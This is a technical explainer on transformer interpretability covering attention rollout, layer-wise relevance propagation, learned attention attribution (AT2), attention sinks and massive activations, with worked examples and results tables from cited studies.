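Both methods clearly improved on raw attention in the late layers. But the first layer's raw weights, which apply to tokens before any mixing, did almost as well as rollout through all six layers. In a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentiment, the correlation with gradients was at most 0.14 for raw attention and both methods in every layer reported.

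Rollout uses only attention weights, so it ignores the length and direction of the value vectors and everything the feed-forward blocks do. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, add that it doesn't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. If a token raises a logit through one route and lowers it by the same amount through another, rollout adds the routes together even though their effects cancel. It also gives the same map whichever class or token is being explained. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states change.

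Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods will favor early tokens in models with a causal mask unless the weights are adjusted first. Attention sinks distort rollout further.

### Carrying the prediction backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from one output, such as the logit of the predicted token, and works backwards. It divides the logit among the units of the last layer, divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, and continues to the input. As Voita and colleagues explain in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, it was originally a method for finding the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Its conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

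```
logit = Σ relevance in the last layer = … = Σ relevance of the input tokens
```

This is easy for a linear step. If y = 2a + 3b, with a = 1 and b = 2, then y is 8, and LRP assigns 2 to a and 6 to b. Setting either input to zero would lower y by the amount assigned to that input.

Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, the attention weights and the value vectors. Chefer and colleagues showed that the standard rule breaks conservation in this case. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, it assigns each factor a relevance of 6, for a total of 12. Residual connections conserve the total but can produce enormous relevance values. In the sum 100 + (−99) = 1, for example, the terms receive relevance of 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues rescale the results in both cases, giving 3 to each factor in the product and about 0.5 to each term in the sum.

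They then combine relevance with the gradients of the chosen class's score. They multiply each attention weight's gradient by its relevance, set negative products to zero and average over heads. The resulting matrix replaces the attention matrix in rollout:

```
A = I + mean over heads of max(0, gradient × relevance)
```

Different classes can now have different maps for the same input. But the formula discards negative values, so the map doesn't show which tokens count against the class.

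*XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced a rule called CP-LRP that treats the attention weights as constants, which makes the head a linear step. In the earlier example with "The cat sat", attention adds 0.22 to the logit of "on", with 0.30 from "sat", nothing from "cat" and −0.08 from "The". CP-LRP passes these amounts back to the three hidden states.

CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys, so it can't explain why an attention head attended where it did. For example, an induction head copies "leys" because the current token matches an earlier "Durs". CP-LRP assigns no relevance to this match, even though the head would have attended elsewhere without it.

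AttnLRP, a method that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, does propagate relevance through the weights. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its rules. It first splits the relevance of the head's output equally between the values and the weights. In the example each side gets 0.11, and the weights' half consists of −0.04 for "The", 0 for "cat" and 0.15 for "sat". A rule for the softmax then passes this half from the weights α to the attention scores z:

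```
R(z_j) = z_j · ( R(α_j) − α_j · Σ_n R(α_n) )
```

The subtraction is there because raising one token's score in the softmax lowers the weights of all the others. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same rule by multiplying each score by the rate at which the output changes with that score.

With scores of 2.77, 1.10 and 0, the rule gives about −0.35, −0.02 and 0. The total relevance changes from 0.11 to −0.37, so the rule does not conserve it here, although You and colleagues describe AttnLRP's rules as locally conserving relevance. *HiLRP* (2026) reports the same problem in real vision transformers, where AttnLRP retained 0.29 of the relevance and CP-LRP 0.82. In one of these models, AttnLRP still located the relevant part of the image better, so a method can lose most of the total relevance and still produce a useful map.

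AttnLRP's equal split also makes attributions depend on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues show with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the model computes 2 × 3 first, the three factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 × 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same either way, and setting any factor to zero lowers the result by 24. The same effect appeared in their test of two small attention networks that computed identical functions in a different order, where the attributions correlated at only 0.79. Those networks had no softmax, whereas in a standard transformer the softmax fixes the order.

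### Learning from ablations which heads to trust

Attribution with Attention (AT2), from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, doesn't trace how the layers mix tokens. It takes the raw weights of every head and learns one coefficient per head, 1,024 of them for Llama-3.1-8B. The score of a source, which can be a token or a sentence in the context, is

```
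score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · a_h(s)
```

Here a_h(s) is the total attention that head h gives to the source, averaged over the response tokens, and θ_h is the head's coefficient.

To train AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples, each with a response from the model. For each example, they repeated the following step 32 times: they hid about half of the tokens, chosen at random, from every head in every layer and recorded the new probability of a sentence in the response. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the logits of the recorded probabilities. Hiding a position also blocks information from other tokens that would have passed through it, so AT2 learns the effect of losing the whole position.

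They evaluated AT2 on new texts with two measures. The first was how much the log-probability of the response fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The second, the linear datamodeling score, was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities of the response across many trials, each removing a random set of sources. Each prediction was the sum of the remaining sources' scores.

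AT2 beat both average attention across all heads and a gradient method on these measures. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each text. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly, so the attention weights contained useful information that averaging obscured. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself. AT2 also worked well when the sources were sentences in a DeepSeek model's written reasoning.

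Each HotpotQA question requires facts from two passages among several. In a practical test on this dataset, the researchers kept only the passages with the highest scores and asked the model again. Its answers improved more than they did when passages were selected with 32 ablations per question.

AT2 adds up separate effects, so it can't represent interactions, such as those between two sentences that give the same fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention supports the whole predicted distribution. If "cat" and "dog" are both likely next words, the model may attend to evidence for both, and AT2 can then attribute the output to the evidence for "dog" even when the model wrote "cat".

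*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the approach to images. For each image region, its method computes each head's average attention to that region, which gives 1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It learns to use these numbers to predict the effect of blocking attention to the region.

### Learning from human annotations

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also trains a predictor on the weights of separate heads, but its training labels mark the words people consider important. The predictor, ExpNet, is a small neural network. For each token, it takes 24 attention weights as input, one in each direction between that token and BERT's classification token for each of the 12 heads in the last layer. Human annotators marked the important words in a dataset of hateful posts. For movie reviews and ungrammatical sentences, the language model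 Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts and people marked the test texts.

Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table shows F1 scores for agreement with the human marks, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Movie reviews | Grammar | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
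| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the highest score on every task. On grammar, random marking beat all 12 existing methods, so it is the harder baseline. ExpNet beat random marking by 0.081, and the 95 percent confidence interval for ExpNet's own score was ±0.079. When Mihaila compared rankings of tokens instead of binary marks, some gradient-based methods did slightly better on grammar and hateful posts.

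These scores measure plausibility, so the study does not measure how well ExpNet predicts the effect of removing text, which AT2 learns to predict. Mihaila defends this choice by arguing that deleting words creates unnatural inputs and that the model may compensate for the missing words.

### Faithfulness and cost

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. The survey attributes much of this disagreement to differences in how the methods define importance, which makes a shared test necessary.

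You et al. compared several methods on BERT sentiment classifiers, using short movie-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, the change in the output after masking one token. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once in increasing and once in decreasing order of relevance, and measured the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap means a better ranking. Integrated gradients, one of the methods in the table, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

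| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Relevance propagation did much better than rollout on every measure. But the rollout formula in You et al. leaves out the identity matrix, so their results may understate how well the original method performs. On short sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did, and You et al. traced most of the difference to AttnLRP's softmax rule in the middle and late layers.

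The last row casts doubt on leave-one-out as a standard. On full reviews, the leave-one-out ranking produced less than half the gap of either LRP method. A long review usually expresses its sentiment in many words, so masking one word changes little even if the words matter together. On long texts, a low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore weaker evidence against a method.

The choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP made less difference in a recent test on language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analyzed 60 cases where a model produced a wrong token, and counted how many top-ranked input tokens had to be masked before the prediction changed. AttnLRP needed 1.7 on average, CP-LRP performed comparably, and plain gradients were less faithful. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every competing method became much less faithful on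 IMDB reviews, while its own method kept a large lead. Independent tests would be needed to confirm that lead.

None of these comparisons includes both AT2 and LRP, so there is no direct evidence on which is more faithful. Their compute requirements are easier to compare.

| Method | Computation per explanation |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Multiplying the attention maps |
| AttnLRP or CP-LRP | One backward pass |
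| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass, after training |
| Separate ablations for each text | At least 32 forward passes for results similar to AT2 |
| Leave-one-out | One forward pass per token |

A forward pass is one run of the model, and a backward pass computes gradients from the output to the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how a single backward pass with modified gradients can compute relevance in the style of AttnLRP. AT2's figure includes the time to recompute attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't store. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes per model, as many as explaining 2,000 texts with 32 ablations each. AT2 therefore saves computation only when explaining more than 2,000 texts with the same model.

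Accurately predicting the effect of removing passages may not identify the ones that support an answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a document that correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a software library. If the model learned this in training, removing the document hardly changes its answer, so the document gets a score near zero. They fine-tuned models on some of the relevant texts and tested four removal-based methods before and after, including the one Cohen-Wang and colleagues used as their reference for AT2. In Llama-3-8B, agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

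Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful. But if faithfulness means identifying what the output depends on, a low score is correct for a passage the model doesn't need, and fine-tuning may well change which passages it needs. The score is misleading only if a reader takes it as a measure of evidence. Trinh and colleagues didn't test AT2, but it learns from the same kind of removal, so it probably gives such passages low scores too.

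## Why the first token draws so much attention

In many language models, most heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. On an attention map, this appears as a dark stripe down the left edge. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When they averaged the attention scores of Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences, recent tokens scored highest in the first two layers, and the first token scored highest in all later layers.

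The first token is often a special start token that the tokenizer places before every text, so it has no meaning of its own. Some models also have attention sinks on periods and line breaks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, list other examples, including BERT's separators and background patches in image models. They count a token as a sink only if it draws a lot of attention and carries little information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) defines sinks by attention alone and leaves open whether they suppress information or pass it on. This broader definition is more useful here because researchers disagree about what sinks contribute.

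### The share of heads with a sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the usual measure, the sink ratio. For each head, they average the attention weight that all T positions give to the first token. They then count the heads, across all layers, whose average exceeds 0.3:

```
ᾱ(head)    = (1/T) · Σ_i α_i1
sink ratio = heads with ᾱ > 0.3 / all heads
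```

They used 100 sequences of 64 tokens. The table gives the sink ratio, in percent, for three kinds of input.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Sinks form even on random tokens, so they don't require meaningful text. The zeros in the last column arise because Mistral and Llama encode position only by rotating queries and keys, so a repeated token has the same hidden state at every position. Every position then attracts attention as strongly as the first, and the sink disperses. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, which keeps the first token distinct.

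Instruction tuning hardly changed the share of attention heads with a sink in Llama models, so sinks evidently form in pretraining. To see when, Gu and colleagues trained models with about 60 million parameters. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and 18 percent of heads had one at the end. Lower learning rates made the sinks weaker, and with too little training data they did not appear. Raising the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share to 41 percent, but much stronger penalties damaged the model and eliminated the sinks.

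The ratio depends on the threshold and falls as texts get longer, so figures from different studies are often not comparable. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used a threshold of 0.8 and found sinks in only 46 percent of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. A single figure for the whole model also hides differences between prompts. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) recorded the first layer in which at least half of the heads had a sink. In Qwen3 this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40 others.

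### What happens when the first tokens leave the cache

Xiao and colleagues discovered how much models depend on sinks while trying to generate very long texts with limited memory. An obvious method is to keep only the most recent tokens in the KV cache. They tested this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, using a cache of 1,024 tokens.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
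| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

A perplexity of 5.40 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Without the first tokens, its predictions were useless. Line breaks worked almost as well as the original tokens, so the benefit can't have come from the meaning of the book's opening words.

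Removing the first tokens harmed some models much more than others. Falcon-7B's perplexity was 17.9 without them and 12.1 with one of them. In Llama-2-7B, keeping one token reduced perplexity from 3,360 to 11.9, but it took four to reach 9.6. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such models use several sinks because their training texts did not all begin with the same token.

The collapse happens because the softmax redistributes a discarded token's weight among the remaining tokens. If the sink holds 0.95 of a head's attention, removing it multiplies every other weight by 20, and this happens in hundreds of heads at once. However, the experiment removed and restored keys and values together, so it can't show whether the model needs only the sink's key, which draws the attention, or also its value vector.

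### Weights that must sum to 1

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the constraint, described in the first section, that a head must distribute its full weight even when no key matches the query. Spreading the weight evenly would still have an effect, because the head would add the average of all the value vectors. With a sink, the head can instead put almost all of the weight on one token. If 999 of a text's 1,000 tokens have a score of 0, the remaining one needs a score of only 9.85 to receive 95% of the attention.

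Gu and colleagues tested the role of the constraint that attention weights sum to 1 by replacing the exponential with a sigmoid, which converts each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. Sinks appeared in 0.4 percent of heads when the researchers used these numbers directly, and in 30 percent when they divided each number by the total so that the weights summed to 1. The models' losses were similar, so the constraint itself seems to cause much of the effect. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes a stronger claim, for tasks in which the model must respond to a trigger.

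This argument doesn't establish which token becomes the sink. The causal mask gives the first token an advantage because every later position can attend to it. The rest of the text also doesn't affect its hidden state. But another early token can become the sink instead. When Gu and colleagues trained a model on texts whose first two tokens were random, the sink moved to the second. When they put the same token in second or third place in every training text, the sink moved there. The extreme values in a sink's hidden state also help it attract attention.

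### A way for a head to add almost nothing

The most widely accepted explanation is that sinks let a head leave the hidden state nearly unchanged. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the start token. In their example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head changes the hidden state a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise. Clark and colleagues had proposed the same function for BERT's separator token.

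Gu and colleagues provide better evidence than short value vectors alone that training favors sinks because they add little. They gave each head an additional learned key, available from every position, and fixed its value vector at zero. In the trained model, 73 percent of heads had a sink on the additional key and none had one on the first token, while the loss was practically unchanged. When they instead fixed the additional value at a sufficiently long vector, only 1.5 percent of heads used the additional key as a sink, and 26 percent had a sink on the first token again. Spare attention therefore goes to a key whose value has little effect, at least in models of this size.

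A head with a sink may still be important. The apostrophe head has a clear function, but it attends to the start token most of the time, so its average attention looks like that of an idle head. This may be one reason Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove so few of the heads in OLMo-2 that attended mainly to the first token.

### Less mixing between tokens

Barbero and colleagues argue that it is useful for an attention head to add almost nothing to the hidden states, because this prevents over-mixing. Over many layers of attention, the hidden states can become so similar that the model loses the differences between tokens. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or non-linear functions, the hidden states approach a common average exponentially fast as layers are added.

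Barbero and colleagues connected this to sinks by deriving an upper limit on how much a small change in one token can affect the final hidden state of another. To calculate the limit, they multiplied the attention weights along each route between the two tokens and added up the results. Attention to the first token reduces the weights on the other routes. The first token also can't pass the change on, because the causal mask prevents it from receiving information from later tokens.

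In a test on Gemma 7B, researchers changed a single word, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the hidden states at other positions changed. Without the start token, the change spread much further, and the attention maps became smoother.

But removing the start token may have disrupted the model in other ways. In the paper's own training runs, models trained with a start token always in first position lost their sinks when it was removed, and their loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its start token as much, some of the additional spread may occur because the model no longer works properly. Models trained without a fixed start token did not have this problem and formed a sink on whatever token came first.

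The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, with the threshold of 0.8, the ratio was 46 percent at 8 billion parameters, 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. These are only three models, and they differ in depth, width and number of heads. Gu and colleagues found a clear increase with size in only one of five families, Pythia. Their lower threshold may have hidden an increase in the Llama models, where nearly all heads already exceeded it.

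Sun, Canziani and colleagues make the narrower proposal that sinks bias individual heads towards nearby text. Such a head can attend to a few recent tokens when they match its query and give the rest of its weight to the sink, leaving very little for distant tokens. This would explain why models trained on very short texts have hardly any sinks, but so would the over-mixing account.

### Value vectors that oppose other tokens

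Cunningham and Cirone conclude that sinks actively suppress information rather than merely absorbing attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vectors had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' vectors had a similarity of about 0.2 with one another. Many small attention weights can add up to a noticeable push in the direction that ordinary value vectors share, and the sink's value vector partly cancels that push.

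Even a short vector can have this effect if its weight is large. Suppose the sink's vector has length 0.3 and a weight of 0.88, and the other tokens together act like one vector of length 1 with a weight of 0.12. If the cosine between the two vectors is −0.2, the sink subtracts 0.88 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.05, from the 0.12 that the other tokens add along their own direction, cancelling over 40 percent of it.

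To test whether the first token's value vector matters, Cunningham and Cirone gradually shortened it in layers 2 to 30, without changing any weights in the affected layer. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector approached zero. When the vector was zero, short outputs from attention heads all pointed in roughly the direction of ordinary value vectors, which they had not done before.

Setting the sink's value vector to zero damages these models, so they depend on that vector as well as on the sink's key. This is weaker evidence that they use the vector for suppression. Under a causal mask, a fixed start token has the same value vector in every text, and later layers may rely on this constant for some other purpose. Setting it to zero would then do damage even if its direction were unrelated to the other tokens.

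Their other argument concerns the length of a head's output. If a sink worked only by having a short vector, they reason, the output should be shortest when the sink receives all of the attention. They observed the shortest outputs at lower weights and approximated the length with this formula:

```
‖o‖² ≈ α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²
```

Here α is the sink's weight, s the length of its vector, κ the typical length of the other vectors, and γ the average dot product between the sink's vector and the others. With s = 0.3, κ = 1 and a cosine of −0.2, the minimum is at α ≈ 0.88. If the vectors are at right angles instead, γ is 0 and the minimum is at α ≈ 0.92. The minimum is below 1 whenever γ < s², so its being below 1 does not show that the sink's vector opposes the others. The case for suppression rests on the measured directions and the change in perplexity.

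### Information stored in a sink

Another view is that sinks store global information about the input, which later tokens can retrieve. This view comes partly from research on vision-language models, which process an image as a sequence of tokens along with the text. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) cites such work but points out that the start token can't contain anything about the particular image or question, because under a causal mask it attends only to itself, though image tokens later in the sequence can.

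Zhu and colleagues let the start token in one layer attend to the whole prompt instead of only to itself. This weakened its sink, and more attention went to meaningful parts of the prompt. In four vision-language models, average accuracy was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with step-by-step prompting alone, with standard deviations of roughly a point. A sink can therefore carry information about the prompt if the model is changed to allow it, but this doesn't show that ordinary start tokens do.

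In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for sinks among the image tokens of ten models. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an even share of the attention to the image and lay outside the object the question was about. In seven models, these sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention to the image.

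In four of the seven models, every layer can attend to the whole prompt. Removing the image sinks in these four changed accuracy by at most three points and barely affected the probabilities for the first token of the answer. This is strong evidence that these tokens don't store important information.

The other three were Gemma-4 models, in which most layers attend only to a limited window and often can't attend to the text's own sink. A few image tokens become sinks instead. Unlike the sinks in the other models, these tokens have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the attention output of their layers. Their content therefore reaches the hidden states, though this doesn't show that it summarizes the image.

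### Which accounts can hold together

The over-mixing account depends on the idea that a head uses a sink to do nothing, and describes how this benefits the whole network. Both ideas are also compatible with a bias towards nearby text, since a head can ignore distant tokens at one position and all tokens at another.

Suppression conflicts with the idea of a purely passive sink, in which only the key matters. But the two accounts overlap, because a value vector that cancels weak contributions also helps the head leave the hidden state unchanged. Gu and colleagues' model with zero-valued sinks suggests that training doesn't require such an opposing vector, though larger models without zero-valued sinks may still have learned to use one.

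The storage account conflicts with the do-nothing account when both refer to the same token in the same head. A value vector close to zero can't deliver much information, and a fixed start token contains no information about the text. Both accounts can be right about different tokens or models, as the contrast between Gemma-4 and the other vision-language models suggests.

### Reading a map with a sink

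When a sink dominates an attention map, researchers often delete the sink's column and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This can make a nearly idle head look highly focused. The table shows two invented heads, with the rescaled weights on the right.

| | Start token | cat | sat | cat, rescaled | sat, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
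| Average | 0.54 | 0.098 | 0.363 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

Head A gives "cat" and "sat" only 2 percent of its attention, but after rescaling it looks as decisive as head B and counts equally in the average. "Sat" receives almost four times as much attention as "cat" in the original weights, but nearly the same amount in the rescaled average. The rescaled weights also describe a computation the model never performed, similar to the one in the cache experiment where perplexity soared.

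It is better to leave the weights as they are, report the sink's share separately and adjust only the color scale so that the other tokens are visible. The most informative rows are often those where the stripe breaks, such as the position after an apostrophe in the Gemma head. Norm-weighted attention or contribution weights can show how little the sink adds directly, but not whether the model still works without it. An experiment on the other tokens should therefore leave the sink in place.

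Before discounting a heavily attended token, researchers should check that it has a short value vector and contributes little to the output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) applies both checks to robot-control models. Gemma-4's image sinks would fail both. In Stable Diffusion 3, masking the most-attended token changed the image considerably.

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction for vision-language models that doesn't rescale the attention map. They found that the keys of image sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text's sink. For each image token with such a key, they reduced the key's component along that direction to the median for the image, without changing queries or values.

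In the four models that can attend to the whole prompt, the freed attention went back to the text's sink. Attention to the object in question stayed about the same, but it stood out more with the image sinks gone. The most-attended image token was never on the object before the correction, but was afterwards in 16 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the model. Forcing the freed attention onto the image instead raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times, without improving accuracy. A map rescaled over the image tokens would likewise exaggerate how much the model attended to the object.

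Zhang and colleagues also used the corrected maps to select a region of the image, and showed the model that region again, enlarged, when it became uncertain. Accuracy improved in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, with a mean gain of 4.3 points, so the corrected maps often locate something useful. But enlarging the region may have given the model new details, so the gain doesn't show that its original answer depended on that region.

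## Massive activations and their effect on outputs

In many language models, the hidden state of an attention sink contains a few extremely large numbers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named these numbers massive activations and tested how changing them affects the model's predictions. An activation here is one cell of the table H, the value of one dimension at one token. It counts as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the table after the same layer.

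### Where they occur

Their main example is Llama-2-7B, where a ten-token text produces about 40,000 activations at each layer, at most four of them massive. The five largest magnitudes they measured were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, against a median of 0.2. The massive activations are always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. If a text has no period or line break, only the first token has them. The feed-forward block in layer 2 produces them abruptly, and they stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

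Other models also use a few fixed dimensions, but the tokens differ.

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token, first period or line break |
| Llama-2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, some words such as "and" and "of" |

Mistral-7B and Mixtral both have massive activations in dimension 2070, which made Sun and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers had started from Mistral-7B. Instruction tuning mostly preserves the locations and values of massive activations.

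Sun and colleagues suggest that massive activations appear on tokens with little meaning because overwriting such tokens loses little information. But in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues also found them on words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models.

Some recent models have no massive activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found massive activations above 1,000 at the first token of Qwen3-235B, but none in GPT-OSS or Qwen3-Next, which have modified attention. All three models still had dimensions with fairly large values at nearly every token, which is a separate phenomenon from massive activations.

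### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues ran each model up to the layer where massive activations first appear, overwrote only those values and then continued the computation. They measured perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five benchmarks, which the models answered without being shown examples. The table gives perplexity for one of the collections, WikiText.

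| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Llama-2-13B, perplexity | Llama-2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the benchmarks offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so random guessing would average about 40 percent. Llama-2-7B therefore did no better than chance with at most four values set to zero. Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did no damage. The infinite perplexity is probably a numerical overflow, since Owen and colleagues got 8,115 when they repeated the test on the same model and collection.

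The mean replacement shows that these cells don't hold vital information about the text, a possibility the zeroing result left open. Sun and colleagues calculated the means on 100 sequences from one dataset and inserted them into texts from others, so the new values held nothing specific to the text. Performance hardly changed, which means the models need the constant but not the variation around it. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to a bias term, the b in y = Wx + b, which is the same for every input x.

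The values do vary a little. In Llama-2-7B the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5 percent. A deviation of that size is hundreds of times larger than an ordinary activation, but RMSNorm removes most of its effect if the massive values at a token rise and fall together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, reports that they do, in almost fixed proportions. The magnitudes above fit this if 2,622 and 1,547 belong to one token and 802 and 477 to another, because the ratio in each pair is about 1.7.

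RMSNorm also helps to explain why zeroing so few cells is so destructive. Suppose the first token has the two largest values, with magnitudes of 2,557 and 1,507, among its 4,096 dimensions. Then

```
RMS ≈ √( (2557² + 1507²) / 4096 ) ≈ 46
```

and RMSNorm shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to about 0.004, leaving aside the learned scale. If the remaining values have an RMS of 0.4, the same 0.2 becomes 0.5 once the two massive values are zero. The next block then reads all the other 4,094 dimensions at more than 100 times their usual size. A token that had looked almost the same in every text now looks like an ordinary word, in a state the model never encountered in training.

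Mean replacement does not test whether the token positions of massive activations matter, because it leaves the large values at the same tokens. The first period comes at a different point in each text, and later layers could still use these values to locate it.

Sun and colleagues got the same results in CLIP ViT-L, an image model whose massive activations occur in fixed dimensions but on different patches from image to image. Setting the two largest activations to zero lowered the model's accuracy significantly, but replacing them with their means had a negligible effect.

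### Models that tolerate zeroing

Owen and colleagues repeated both interventions on 18 language models, one of which, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. The table shows perplexity on WikiText for seven of the others, measured with a start token before each text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
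| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

The values are therefore constant in a wide range of models, but only some models need them. There are small exceptions to the constancy. When Gemma-3-12B was run without a start token, replacing the values with their means raised its perplexity on web text from 24.9 to 26.8.

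Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Most models without gated feed-forward blocks tolerated zeroing, but Falcon-7B did not, and Phi-4 tolerated it despite having gates. They also noticed a weak tendency for zeroing to do more harm in models whose massive activations rise sharply in the first few layers, stay level and fall sharply at the end, as in Llama-2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, which was hardly affected, the activations grow in several steps.

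The method may account for some of this tendency. Owen and colleagues zeroed the values once, at the layer where they first appear. If later layers normally add to these values, those layers may restore them after the intervention, and the model will seem not to depend on them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models by holding three massive dimensions at zero, or at their median, after every block.

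Massive activations can also depend on the start token. Sun and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, although developers often train models with one. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B only when the start token was present, and leaving it out raised perplexity on WikiText from 6.40 to 311 million. This supports the earlier doubt about Barbero and colleagues' test of over-mixing, since Gemma 7B probably no longer worked without its start token.

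### A near-constant part of the attention output

Sun and colleagues also looked for the bias in the output of attention. Let C be the set of tokens with massive activations, which receive most of the attention. A head's output at position k then has two parts:

```
o_k = Σ_{j in C} α_kj v_j  +  Σ_{j not in C} α_kj v_j
```

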